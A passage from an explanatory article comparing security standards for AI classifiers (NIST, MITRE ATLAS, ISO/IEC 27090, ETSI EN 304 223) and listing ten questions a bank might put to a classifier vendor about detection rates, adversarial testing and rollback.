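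EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI (2026) announced in January, sets baseline security requirements from design to retirement. It builds on an earlier specification that, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that organisations can track. The standard is the most useful of the four for a contract because buyers can download it free and ask a supplier for evidence on each point.

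| Framework | What it provides | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Names and categories for attacks | Writing the threat model |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques, countermeasures and cases | Choosing realistic attacks to test |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Short guidance on each threat | Briefing managers and risk staff |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements | Contracts and checks on suppliers |

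A bank could follow all four and still not know whether its classifier detects 40% or 90% of adaptive attacks. Another standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is more relevant to that question because it covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Talluri reports that a draft went to a ballot in February 2026.

### Questions for a vendor

Many organisations buy their classifiers and can't see inside them. They can still do most of the procedure themselves if the contract allows it, so they should ask these questions before they sign:

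1. What are the detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold we would use, and how many illicit cases did you test? What precision would that give at our base rate?
2. Which attackers did you have in mind, what could they change, and how many attempts did they get?
3. Who designed the attacks? Did they know how your defences work, and did their attacks succeed against an undefended version?
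4. What was the lowest detection rate under any attack, for each category of case? An average isn't enough.
5. When did you last add a new attack to your tests, and what did it find?
6. May we attack the system ourselves, with help from specialists of our choice, and report what we find to our regulator?
7. Can criminals buy, rent or query the same product? If another customer's system is fooled, how soon will you tell us?
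8. How long does a fix take to reach us, including any new certification?
9. Do you retrain on randomly inspected cases, or only on cases that the classifier flagged?
10. Can we change the threshold, return to an earlier version or switch the classifier off without stopping our service, and will you take part in a rehearsal?
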